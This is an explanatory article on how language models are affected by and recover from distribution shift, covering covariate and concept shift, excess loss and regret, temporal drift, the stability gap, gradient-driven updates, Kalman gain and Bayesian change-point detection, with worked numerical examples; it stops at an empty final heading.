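# Distribution shift and rapid adaptation in language models

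## What adaptation after a distribution shift means and how it is measured

Distribution shift is a change in the statistics of a model's input data, relative to the data it was trained on or saw earlier. It occurs, for example, when a coding assistant trained on public code is used in a company with its own conventions. Finkler, Janssen and colleagues (2026) describe such a case from IBM in *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes*. The models had to fill in the arguments of a logging call in a private codebase, where the house style puts a severity level and then a list of variables between a begin marker and an end marker. GPT-OSS-120B, the larger of two open-weight models from OpenAI, received the whole file up to that point as input. It got three of the required arguments and one of the optional ones, and left out the markers. The smaller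 GPT-OSS-20B put the arguments in the wrong order. A much smaller model, which the IBM team had trained further on the private code, produced usable values for every required argument and three of the four optional ones.

*Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a blind trial with 29,000 developers at Google. Some used the general Gemini model, and others used a version trained further on Google's internal code. Developers could eventually get the general model to handle internal build rules and imports correctly, but this took significantly more turns of conversation than with the further-trained version.

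### A claim with three links

According to one conjecture, a distribution shift raises the model's prediction error, and that error drives an update that changes the model's later predictions. Under this conjecture, earlier training makes the model recover faster than one starting from nothing.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. A codebase can be new to a model and still easy to predict, which leaves no loss in performance to recover from, though there is decent evidence that shifts often hurt. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) describes modern language models as brittle on data that differs from their training data, and *Learning from Execution* (2026) reports a sharp drop in coding performance where companies rely on private libraries. The assistant can also guess wrong without the model receiving any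 feedback, as when the developer deletes the suggestion and types the right line in another window. Or the model can update slowly because its earlier training still biases it toward a public convention that is wrong in this company.

A model can also improve without any error signal. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a model reading a handwritten character that could be a 2 with a loop or a double-storey "a". If the user's other 2s have no loops, the model can lean towards "a" even though nobody has corrected it. Error falls after the shift in this case, but errors did not cause the improvement, so a falling error curve is not by itself evidence that the model learned from its errors.

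### Covariate shift and concept shift

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines a distribution shift as any difference between the training and test distributions. This definition is broad, and two kinds of shift need separate names.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. Under concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes, as the usual name for a soft drink does between parts of the United States. For a language model, the input is the text so far and the answer is the text that comes next. If database code is far more common at the company than on the public internet, but is written in ordinary C++, the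 shift is covariate. If the same half-written logging call now needs different arguments, it is a concept shift.

Whether a model needs updating depends on the type of shift. A model that had learned the correct rule for every input would need no update after a covariate shift. After a concept shift, even a model that was perfect on the old data would give wrong answers, and only new evidence could reveal the change. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which all cats become "dogs" overnight and all dogs become "cats", while the pictures stay the same. A learner that sees only the pictures could not detect the change. A language model reading existing text has an advantage, because the text always supplies the correct next word, but when the model is generating text, someone has to supply the correction.

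Some real cases don't fit the two definitions neatly. A function name that exists only inside the company, for example, has no old right answer to compare with the new one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) addresses this by defining concept shift over pairs of old and new points. It pairs them using optimal transport, a technique that matches the points of two distributions while keeping the total distance between paired points small. This measure has a unique value even when the old and new inputs do not overlap.

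### Log-loss and excess loss

A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Kini and colleagues write the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, P(x) = ∏ P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁). Developers train the model to maximize this probability for the texts in the training set.

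The log-loss on a token, also called surprisal, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is measured in nats. Log-losses can be added across tokens, which is easier than multiplying probabilities. If the assistant gave the company's severity code a probability of 0.05, its log-loss on that token would be about 3.0 nats. With a probability of 0.8, it would be about 0.2 nats.

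Some of that loss is unavoidable for any model. Finkler and colleagues point out that a programmer's choice of severity level is partly discretionary, so no completion tool can reliably guess it. Excess loss removes this part by subtracting the log-loss of a predictor that knows the new distribution from the model's log-loss. If such a predictor would have given the severity code a probability of 0.8 and the assistant gave it 0.05, the excess is about 2.8 nats. The excess can be negative on a single token by luck, but not on average, because no predictor does better in expectation than the true distribution. Raw loss can rise after a shift merely because the new text is less predictable, even when the model has nothing left to learn.

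### Context and weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts through gradient steps. In each step, a program computes, for each weight, how the loss on a batch of text would change if that weight increased slightly. It then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate controls how far each weight moves. The model uses the new weights for everything it does afterwards.

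The context is whatever is currently in the model's input, such as the open file, the instructions, the conversation so far, and any documentation a search tool has fetched. It is lost when the session ends unless the surrounding software saves some of it or the developers later retrain the model on it.

A model with fixed weights can still adapt within its context, as even a simple fixed rule can. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) uses such a rule as a baseline for predicting strings of zeros and ones. After n symbols, of which c were ones, the rule gives the next symbol a probability of (c + ½)/(n + 1) of being a one. The formula never changes, but its output goes from 0.5 at the start to 0.86 after nine ones in ten symbols. The neural networks in the same study were trained by gradient steps on log-loss, then tested with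 their weights frozen. On strings whose statistics jumped at hidden moments, the frozen networks nearly matched the best possible predictor, as long as the jumps followed the pattern they had trained on.

The formula also shows that a predictor can adapt without adapting quickly. After a hundred ones and then ten zeros, it still gives the next zero a probability of only 0.09, a loss of 2.4 nats. With its counts reset at the change point, the moment when one data-generating process replaces another, it would give a probability of 0.95, a loss of 0.05 nats. Both versions apply the same rule to the same ten zeros, but the second has better information about when to discard earlier data. Training might supply that kind of information.

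Finkler and colleagues at IBM compared putting examples in a model's context with further training of its weights. They counted the character edits needed to turn the best opening stretch of the model's answer into the correct code. On logging calls in a large database codebase, an 8-billion-parameter model started at 347 edits. Putting a few similar examples into its context brought that to 170, and further training brought it to 129. On ordinary function calls, the examples made almost no difference (84 to 82), while further training halved the distance to 42. The test sets were small (36 and 80 cases), and the training used 200,000 examples, so the figures indicate how much each method helps rather than how quickly it works. They suggest that a model may not use relevant material well even when it is in the context. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) similarly argues that research on private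 libraries has concentrated on retrieving the documentation and somewhat neglected whether the model can then call the library correctly.

### Two measures of speed

Recovery time is the number of tokens, examples or training steps after a shift until excess loss falls below a stated level. Cumulative excess loss, or regret, is the sum of excess loss over all steps. Genewein and colleagues use regret as their main measure. Zero regret in their work would mean predicting as well as a predictor that knew when each change came and what the new statistics were.

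The two can rank learners in opposite orders. The invented figures below give the average excess loss per token for two learners after the same shift.

| Tokens after the shift | Learner A (nats) | Learner B (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 101–200 | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| 201–300 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 301–400 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 401–500 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 501–600 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Regret over 600 tokens | 195 | 420 |

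With a recovery threshold of 0.1 nats, B recovers after 200 tokens and A after 500. Yet B accumulates more than twice as much regret, because its predictions are very poor until it recovers. At a threshold of 0.35 nats, A recovers first, after 100 tokens rather than B's 200. Regret also depends on where counting stops. If A had stayed at 0.20 nats indefinitely, its total regret would have overtaken B's after 2,000 tokens. A claim that one model adapts "faster" therefore means little without the threshold or the stopping point. The better measure depends on the use. Regret suits a developer who loses time to each bad suggestion, while a developer who can let the assistant warm up before relying on it cares more about recovery time.

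Measured curves have the same general shape. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on sequences of 30 input-output pairs in which the linear rule linking input to output changed partway. In the test, the rule changed after the twelfth pair and the weights stayed fixed throughout. Squared error, used here instead of log-loss, rose sharply at the change for every version of the model and then fell, sooner in versions that had information about exactly when the change occurred. Before the change, models without advance notice also made larger errors on the old rule, which the researchers attribute to hedging against a switch that might already have happened. Measuring error only from the change point onward leaves out these earlier errors.

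Total regret can hide whether a system was slow to notice a change or slow to learn after it, so it also helps to break the total into parts. A proof in *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026), a control theory paper, splits regret into three parts: the regret per step before the system detects a change multiplied by the detection delay, the regret from exploring afterwards, and small remaining errors. A language model does not have such distinct phases, but slow detection and slow learning are still different faults. Relearning has a further measure, savings, which is the reduction in training when a model learns something for a second time.

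### Being right at once, picking out a known task, learning a new one

People use "fast adaptation" for three quite different things. The first is generalisation, where the model is right from the first token on the new data, so its recovery time is zero. In the second, the model starts out wrong and then identifies, from a few clues, a task it learned in training, as when an assistant infers that a project uses a well-known public logging library instead of the language's built-in one. In the third, the model learns a mapping that was absent from its training, such as the private logging call at IBM.

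Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, count as in-context learning any case where earlier context lowers the loss on later predictions by a non-trivial amount. Recognising a task and learning one both meet this definition, and loss falls in both cases, so telling them apart takes a test designed to do so. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, devised one using 16 classification datasets. In one condition they gave the examples random labels, so a model could recognise the kind of task, such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative, but could learn nothing from how reviews and labels were paired. In another they removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, reassigned for each test item, so the model had to learn the pairing from the examples.

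With random labels, a model of 350 million parameters beat chance by around ten points after eight examples, and using larger models or more examples helped little. With arbitrary symbols, small models did poorly, but large ones kept improving with more examples, and with 16 examples two of the largest matched their own performance with the proper labels. Those models are several generations old. The researchers also concede that mapping new symbols onto old concepts might be only an advanced form of recognition, so the experiment separates recognition from learning less cleanly than it appears to.

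Training can even favour recognising old tasks at the expense of learning new ones. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) studies a simple learner trained on a fixed set of tasks, where the best strategy is to treat every new context as one of those tasks. In the middle phase of learning, it nearly recovers a task it has never seen, but later its answers drift towards the nearest training task. In a test on familiar tasks, this drift would look like better adaptation.

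*CL-bench* (2026) tests language models on 1,899 tasks that use realistic material and require new knowledge from the supplied context. GPT-5.1 did best of the models tested that February, solving 23.7% of the tasks. Stronger models have come out since, so this figure is presumably out of date. The score measures whether a model learned from the context, but not how many tokens the learning took.

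## When a shift raises the error on familiar inputs

A covariate shift can greatly raise a model's average loss by making high-loss inputs more common, but if the weights are fixed, the shift alone does not raise the loss on any particular input. The loss on a familiar input can rise only if the right answer, the text around the input, or the model's weights change.

### The two parts of log-loss

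Let x be everything in the model's context at some position, p(y | x) the true probability that token y comes next, and q(y | x) the probability the model assigns to it. The expected log-loss on x, summing over every token that could come next, is

L(x) = −Σ p(y | x) ln q(y | x) = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

The first term, H(p) = −Σ p ln p, is the entropy, the unavoidable part of the loss. The second, D(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p/q), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which equals the expected excess loss on that input. It is zero when the model's probabilities q match the true probabilities p, and positive otherwise.

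Under a pure covariate shift, p(y | x) stays the same for every x. If the model's weights are fixed, q(y | x) also stays the same, so the loss L(x) on each input doesn't change. The shift changes only P(x), the share of each input in the average loss, Σ P(x) L(x).

Suppose easy inputs have a loss of 0.1 nats and make up 90% of the mix, while hard inputs have a loss of 2.0 nats and make up the other 10%. The average loss is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.29 nats. If the mix shifts to half easy and half hard, the average more than triples, to 1.05 nats, even though the loss on each input is unchanged. A developer watching only the average would probably conclude that the model had got worse.

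An update can reduce only the part of the 2.0 nats that is divergence, because training cannot lower the entropy. Removing any divergence on the hard inputs would lower the average loss more after the shift, because those inputs are now more common.

The result holds for exact inputs, but the same long text rarely reaches a language model twice. In practice, people compare losses on groups of similar inputs, such as database queries, and the mix within a group can also shift. A higher loss within a group is therefore evidence of changed answers or changed weights only if the group is fairly narrow.

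### When the right answer changes

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.95 to the old answer and 0.05 to the answer that has now replaced it. Its loss rises from 0.05 nats to 3.0. If the new answer is certain, the entropy is zero and all 3.0 nats are divergence. If only half the teams in a company have switched to the new convention, and nothing in the file indicates which team wrote it, the expected loss is about 1.5 nats. About 0.7 of that is entropy, which no model could avoid without more information.

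The more confident a model was in the old answer, the larger its loss after the change. A model that gave the new answer a probability of 0.01 would lose 4.6 nats, compared with 3.0 at a probability of 0.05, so better training on the old data can lead to a larger error after the change. In *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024) worked out when this happens for ridge regression, which fits a linear rule while penalising large coefficients.

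In their setting, the training data follow a rule with coefficients β, and the test data follow a different rule with coefficients β̃. With no training data, the fitted coefficients are all zero. With unlimited data they equal β. If the input features are independent and equally variable, the error in each case is the squared distance from the fitted coefficients to β̃:

- no data: κ²‖β‖²
- unlimited data: (1 − 2κ cos θ + κ²)‖β‖²

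Here κ is the length of the new coefficient vector divided by the length of the old one, and θ is the angle between them. The second error is smaller only if κ cos θ is greater than ½. When the new rule is as long as the old one but points more than 60 degrees away from it, learning the old rule is worse than always predicting zero. At 80 degrees, a model trained on unlimited data from the old rule has about 1.65 times the error of a model trained on no data.

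Ridge regression learns the effects of high-variance features before those of low-variance features. If the shift affects only low-variance features, more data improves the predictions at first, but if the shift is strong enough, adding still more data makes them worse.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested a small transformer they had trained on about a million linear rules in 32 dimensions. They filled its context with examples of one rule and asked for a prediction under another. A longer context helped when the two rules were similar and hurt when they were very different, which closely matched the theory. None of the examples came from the new rule, so the experiment measures the damage from old evidence but not how quickly the model recovers.

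### When the surrounding text changes

The input to a language model is the whole text so far, so the same sentence can need a different continuation in a different document. Earlier examples in a prompt can also interfere with later ones. In either case, the model's loss may be higher on a familiar-looking sentence even though the right answer to the full input hasn't changed.

Adding a date to the context can turn a concept shift into a covariate shift. The answer to the undated question "Who is the prime minister of New Zealand?" changed in late 2017, when Jacinda Ardern took office, so a model trained before then faces a concept shift. If the question includes a date, its answer doesn't change. The 2018 version is a new input, and the shift is covariate. Because the date separates the new question from the old one, a model can learn the new answer without unlearning the old one, though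 the date doesn't supply the missing fact.

If the answer is in the context, an old model may do as well as a new one. Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (*Mind the Gap*, 2021) gave models news articles from 2009 with questions about them. A model trained on news up to the end of 2008 and one trained on a further year of news both scored 0.47 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer.

The same DeepMind team measured perplexity, the exponential of the average log-loss, on words that were new or had suddenly become common, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning. The first time such a word appeared in an article, the perplexity was 695, or about 6.5 nats. The second time, it fell to 76, or 4.3 nats, if the first appearance was still in the model's memory. If it wasn't, the perplexity was over 2,700, or 7.9 nats. Words that recur only after a long gap may be harder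 to predict anyway, so memory may not explain the whole difference.

### Text newer than the training data

Deployed models constantly process text written after their training data ended. This shift combines new topics and new kinds of document with questions whose answers have changed. Lazaridou and colleagues measured its effect with pairs of 287-million-parameter models trained on equal amounts of text. One model in each pair trained only on text up to September 2017, while the other's training data included some text from 2018 and 2019. Both then predicted unseen documents from those two years. The model trained only on the earlier text had 6% higher perplexity on one news collection, 16% higher on another and 8% higher on scientific abstracts. These gaps equal between 0.06 and 0.15 nats per word in log-loss.

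The gap widened with each month after the cutoff. It grew fastest for proper nouns and numbers, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle articles. A model 60% larger had lower perplexity throughout, but its performance declined at the same rate. Both models were tiny by current standards, though later work at larger scale has found the same decline.

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) used 114 monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on the first month and then updated them on each later month. After each update, they measured the model's log-loss on every month and subtracted that of a reference model trained on all the months together. The table gives the results for models trained only on the newest month at each update. A negative figure means the model did better than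 the reference.

| Test text | Earlier months | Same month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl as a whole | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| News pages in Common Crawl | 0.071 | −0.001 | 0.099 |
| Stack Overflow answers | 0.017 | 0.045 | 0.142 |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.020 | −0.002 | 0.175 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.054 | 0.070 | 0.065 |
| Mathematics Stack Exchange answers | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.013 |

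Perplexity is calculated over answers for the two question-and-answer sites and over tokens for the rest, so it can only be compared safely within a row. The last column averages over every later month, up to eleven years ahead for the earliest models.

How quickly a model goes out of date depends heavily on the subject. Loss rose sharply on later text for PyTorch, a programming library first released in 2016, but hardly at all for NumPy, which dates from 1995. On mathematics, the models did better on text from later months than on text from the current month. Li and colleagues explain that the crawls before 2016 held the most useful material for that subject.

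Li and colleagues also separated Wikipedia facts that had changed between snapshots from facts that had not. From the current month to later months, the error rose by 0.046 nats for changed facts and 0.025 for unchanged ones. The increase for unchanged facts may not reflect drift on familiar inputs, because a fact that stayed the same between two snapshots in 2022 might still be new to a model whose training stopped in 2015.

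Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of web text in three large collections. For text from year t, they subtracted the loss of the model trained on year t from the loss of the model trained on year s. This excess loss grew smoothly with the distance between the years. It was larger when an older model predicted newer text, the case that matters in deployment, than when a newer model predicted older text.

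Part of that drift comes from how people collect web text. In 2017 Common Crawl began to cover many more sites, and the number of distinct hosts doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. This changed the mix of inputs without necessarily changing the correct answer for any given input.

Current models also score differently on material from different years. Thomas and colleagues found that two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored lower on later years in a test of predicting scientific citations but higher on later years in questions about news. The news articles ended in 2020, presumably well before the models' training data did, so the news result doesn't measure performance on text from after the training cutoff.

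### When the weights have moved

Training a model on newer text to remedy drift can raise its loss on inputs it used to handle well. The passages on an old web page and their right continuations don't change, so in the decomposition, p stays fixed and the loss rises because q moves away from it.

As the "earlier months" column shows, after the models trained on later months of Common Crawl, their average loss on earlier months was 0.082 nats above the reference. When Li and colleagues drew half of each update's text from earlier months, a technique called replay, that figure fell to 0.007. Replay also made the models fit the current month slightly worse, raising their loss relative to the reference from −0.011 to 0.007.

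*When to Review* (2026) reports a much larger loss of old knowledge in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. Further training on new documents nearly tripled its perplexity on Wikipedia facts from before its cutoff, an increase in loss of about 1.1 nats. This happened whether or not the facts had changed between snapshots. Reviewing old material at spaced intervals held the increase in perplexity to about 30%.

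Some of the increase in error is temporary. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) coined the term "stability gap" for a sharp drop in performance on old tasks at the start of a new one, followed by a partial or full recovery. They tested their models after every update. Other researchers had mostly missed the gap because they tested only at the end of each task.

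In one experiment, a network learned to classify 100 kinds of image in 20 tasks of five kinds each, while replaying stored examples. Its final accuracy averaged 32.9% over all the tasks, but its lowest accuracy on each earlier task during training averaged 0.5%. When accuracy was tested only every thousand updates, that average low appeared to be 3.6%.

A second experiment varied the size of the shift. The network learned handwritten digits in three stages, with the images rotated further at each stage. Increasing the rotation per stage from 10 to 80 degrees lowered final accuracy by 6.6 percentage points. The average low point in accuracy fell much further, from 94.3% to 69.2%, so measuring accuracy only at the end of training would miss most of the damage from the larger shift.

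Their explanation starts from the two gradients that replay combines:

total gradient = α × (gradient on the new task) + (1 − α) × (gradient on the old tasks)

At the switch, the network has settled on a good solution for the old tasks, so the gradient on those tasks is close to zero. The first few steps follow the new task's gradient almost entirely and move the weights away from the old solution. The loss on the old tasks then rises, their gradient grows, and the network relearns part of what it lost. Methods that penalise changes to important weights have a similar weakness, because the penalty is zero until the weights have moved. This explanation fits GEM less well, since GEM tries to block any update that would raise the loss on old tasks, yet it had a larger gap than plain replay.

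This kind of drop can happen without a shift. *Chunking* (2023) found sudden drops in nearly all its tests when data from a single distribution arrived in successive chunks. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) describes earlier work in which the drop appeared even with all the old data available for replay. Larger shifts make the drop deeper, as with the rotated digits, but some of it seems to come from how gradient training restarts on new data.

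In *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in language models. They trained OpenLlama-3B, an open model that already had general training, on 50 billion tokens of medical text. Its average accuracy on four medical tests dropped over the first 5 billion tokens, then rose above its starting point. Meanwhile its perplexity on medical encyclopedia text fell steadily, which means the model was getting better at predicting medical text even while its test accuracy was dropping.

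They suggest that the early updates damaged the model's general ability to follow instructions, which it needed to use its new medical knowledge. Accuracy on common-sense questions also dipped and recovered, which is consistent with this explanation. The rest of their evidence is indirect. Early in training, the weights in the lower layers changed more than those in the upper layers, where earlier studies place task-specific knowledge. The model recovered faster when it was trained several times over a smaller, better selection of text, mixed in proportions like those of the original training data.

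The initial dip could be due to chance. Guo and colleagues measured accuracy once every 5 billion tokens, so the dip rests on very few points. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) also found that task scores often reverse direction during ordinary training, even at late stages. Chance is less likely, though, because a second model with 1.1 billion parameters had the same dip on the medical tests. Still, *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual training, calls the stability gap "theoretically underexplained", which seems fair.

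### When a model cannot fit every input

Retraining can raise the error on old inputs even when it has fully converged and the right answers haven't changed. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed this problem in 2000. A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the true rule everywhere. Its best fit is then a compromise that depends on which inputs are common.

Suppose the true rule is y = x² and a model can only fit straight lines. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the line with the smallest squared error is y = x − 1/6. For inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2, it is y = 3x − 13/6. At x = 0.5, the true value is 0.25, but the first line gives 0.33 and the second gives −0.67. This is a covariate shift because the inputs changed and the rule did not, yet the model retrained on the new inputs is much worse on the old ones.

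Shimodaira's remedy weights each training example by how much more common its input is in the new data than in the old. A correctly specified model doesn't need this if it has enough data, because the same parameters are best for every mix of inputs. Nguyen and colleagues point out that misspecification can also make adding data harmful without any shift, so they studied correctly specified models to be sure that the harm they found came from the changed rule.

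Large language models can represent far more than straight lines, but their capacity is finite. Li and colleagues' results show something like this compromise. Spreading each update's replay equally over all the months seen so far improved the same-month figure for mathematics from 0.030 to −0.025 but worsened the figure for PyTorch from −0.002 to 0.119. No single mix of training text was best for both. A limited training budget could also produce this trade-off, so these results don't prove that the models were misspecified.

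### Errors without feedback

A model generating an answer has only its own probabilities, q, and no correct next token to check them against. The entropy of q is the loss to expect if those probabilities are right. For a model that gives 0.95 to one answer and 0.05 to another, this is 0.2 nats. If the second answer then replaces the first as the correct one, the true loss rises to 3.0 nats but the entropy stays at 0.2, so the output doesn't show that the error has risen.

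The model's internal activations may reveal a little more. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a linear classifier, or probe, to detect from the activations of six models which facts had gone out of date. Its AUROC, the chance of ranking a randomly chosen outdated fact above a current one, was between 0.83 and 0.95, where guessing would give 0.5. Facts can only go out of date after the training cutoff, so a probe could score well just by detecting the year in the question, but the reported scores come from a test designed to rule this out.

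Even so, such a probe cannot detect the change in the world itself, because a model with fixed weights produces the same activations for the same prompt whether or not the fact has changed. At most, the probe can learn from examples that people have already labelled which facts are likely to have changed. It might be useful for triggering a search for newer information, but it does not provide the right answer.

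Developers who rely on old test scores can have the same blind spot. Thomas and colleagues checked how well past results on LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of programming problems, predicted a model's accuracy in the following month. The average prediction error more than doubled when the results were twelve months old instead of one.

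## How prediction error sets the size and speed of an update

When the correct next token is available, gradient training turns the model's error into a change in its weights. The size of the change is the gradient multiplied by the learning rate, and usually only the gradient depends on the error. A model can therefore make larger updates after a distribution shift even if its learning rate stays the same. In some situations, a good learner should also raise the learning rate.

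### The gradient of the log-loss

The last layer of a language model gives every token j a score z(j), known as a logit. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities:

q(j) = exp(z(j)) / Σₖ exp(z(k))

If token y comes next, the log-loss is −ln q(y) = −z(y) + ln Σₖ exp(z(k)). Differentiating this gives the gradient on each logit:

- for the token that came next: q(y) − 1
- for every other token: q(j)

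Averaged over all possible next tokens, the gradient on the logit z(j) is q(j) − p(j), the predicted probability minus the actual one. Plain gradient descent multiplies this by the learning rate η and subtracts the result from the logit. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.8, that token's logit rises by 0.2η. At a probability of 0.05, it rises by 0.95η, almost five times as much.

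*Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) analyses the simplest model of this kind, a table with one row of logits for each possible current token. Each training step changes these logits directly. In a full network, the error passes back through many layers, so the change in each weight also depends on the network's activations, but a larger output error still tends to produce a larger step.

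Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to an old answer and 0.05 to its replacement, then sees the replacement several times. With η = 1, its logits change as follows.

| Observation | Probability of the new answer beforehand | Rise in its logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.23 |

The steps shrink as the error falls, even though the learning rate is constant. The gradient also cannot exceed 1, while the log-loss has no upper limit, so a model that is confidently wrong has more to correct but takes hardly any larger steps. If the model had started with a probability of 0.01 for the new answer, its first step would have been only slightly larger, at 0.99, and would have raised the probability to just 0.07.

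Raising the learning rate would speed up recovery, but it would also enlarge the model's response to errors that are pure chance. The trade-off is easiest to see in the delta rule, which estimates an average from noisy readings:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reading − old estimate)

Here α is the learning rate. When the true average jumps, a fraction (1 − α)ⁿ of the gap between it and the estimate remains after n readings. Even when the average is constant, noise with variance R makes the estimate vary around it with variance αR/(2 − α). At α = 0.1, halving the gap takes seven readings and the estimate's variance is about 0.05R. At α = 0.5, it takes one reading, but the variance is about 0.33R. No fixed rate is best both just after a jump and long after it.

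### The Kalman gain

The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity from noisy measurements, calculates the rate instead of fixing it. If P is the variance of the learner's uncertainty about the quantity and R is the variance of the measurement noise, the learning rate, or gain, is

K = P / (P + R)

With R = 1, the gain is 0.09 when P = 0.1 and 0.8 when P = 4. If a reading is 2 units above the prediction, the confident learner (P = 0.1) raises its estimate by 0.18 and the uncertain one (P = 4) by 1.6. Both have the same error, so the difference comes entirely from the gain.

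Each reading also reduces the uncertainty to (1 − K)P. If P starts at 4, the gain falls from 0.8 to 0.44, 0.31 and 0.24 over the next three readings, and is below 0.1 by the tenth. *Widely used bandit tasks elicit diverging belief updating phenotypes in healthy adults*, a psychology paper, points out that this forces slow updating whenever confidence is high. Designers can stop the gain from falling to zero by adding uncertainty at each step to represent slow drift. With a drift variance of 0.01 per step, the gain settles at about 0.1.

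In the basic filter, however, the size of the errors has no effect on the gain. A reading far from the prediction reduces P as much as one that matches it. The filter handles steady drift well, but responding to a sudden jump requires a learner that uses its errors to judge whether something has changed.

### Bayesian online change-point detection

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, gave an exact method for data whose statistics stay constant for a while and then jump. Paul Fearnhead and Zhen Liu developed it independently that year, according to *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013). The method assigns a probability to every possible run length, the time since the last change point. It requires a hazard rate, the chance that the current run ends at the next step. If changes are equally likely at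 any time and come every 250 steps on average, the hazard rate is 1/250.

At each new observation, the program does the following:

1. For each possible run length, it calculates how probable the observation was, given only the data in that run.
2. It multiplies the run's probability by this figure and by one minus the hazard rate. This is the case in which the run continues.
3. It multiplies the same two quantities by the hazard rate instead and adds up the results. This is the case in which a new run starts.
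4. It rescales all the probabilities to sum to one, and updates the statistics kept for each run.
5. It predicts the next observation by averaging the runs' predictions, weighted by their probabilities.

After a hundred ones, the earlier counting rule for strings of zeros and ones gives a zero a probability of 0.005, whereas a fresh count gives it 0.5. If the hazard rate is 1%, the odds that a change has just happened start at 1 to 99. A single zero multiplies them by about 100, which makes them roughly even, and a second zero raises them to about 50 to 1. This calculation compares only an unbroken run with a change just before the first zero. After the second zero, the prediction depends almost entirely on the new data. The new run has so few observations that each one changes the prediction a lot, so the effective learning rate jumps and then declines as the run grows.

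Adams and MacKay demonstrated the method on 4,050 measurements from drilling a well, three years of daily returns on the Dow Jones index, and the dates of British coal-mining disasters between 1851 and 1962. In the well data, the inferred run length dropped to zero where the measurements visibly jumped, and the predictions became less certain immediately afterwards. They didn't compare the method's accuracy with that of other methods. The computation per step grows with the length of the data unless the program discards very improbable run lengths.

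The method also assumes that the statistics before and after a change are unrelated. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) therefore labels it "runlength with prior reset". A complete reset would suit a language model badly. When a company adopts a new logging convention, the grammar of C++ stays the same, but a model that discarded the grammar along with the old convention would have to relearn it.

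### How expecting change speeds up recovery

A smaller example shows how much the hazard rate affects an update. Suppose a source is in one of two states, A or B, and each observation favours one state over the other by 2 to 1. A learner starts at even odds and sees 20 observations in a row that favour A, then a run that favours B.

If the learner assumes the state never changes, each observation doubles or halves the odds on A. After the first 20, the odds are 2²⁰, or about a million, to 1. It then takes 20 observations favoring B to bring them back to even.

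A second learner allows a 1% chance that the state switches at each step. Before each new observation, it moves its probability p for A slightly towards one half:

p → 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p)

It then doubles or halves the odds as before. Because of the extra step, the odds on A never rise above about 99 to 1. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* derives the same rule using the log of the odds and shows that it is optimal when the chance of a switch is constant.

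| Observations for B | Odds on A, no change allowed | Odds on A, 1% chance of a switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 | 99 |
| 1 | 524,288 | 25 |
| 2 | 262,144 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 131,072 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 1.06 |
| 6 | 16,384 | 0.53 |

The second learner begins to consider B more likely than A at the sixth observation favoring B. The first of those six observations cuts its odds on A by a factor of four. The evidence alone would cut them by a factor of two. The rest of the drop comes from allowing for a switch, which has the most effect when the learner is nearly certain.

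With a 10% chance of a switch per step, the learner would pass even odds at the second observation, but its odds on A would never exceed about 9 to 1, however long the source stayed in that state. If the source is in state A and a third of its observations favour B, two given observations will both favour B one time in nine, and six will all favour B one time in 729. A learner that expects frequent change therefore recovers sooner after a real switch, but more often infers a switch that hasn't happened.

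### Do people raise their learning rate?

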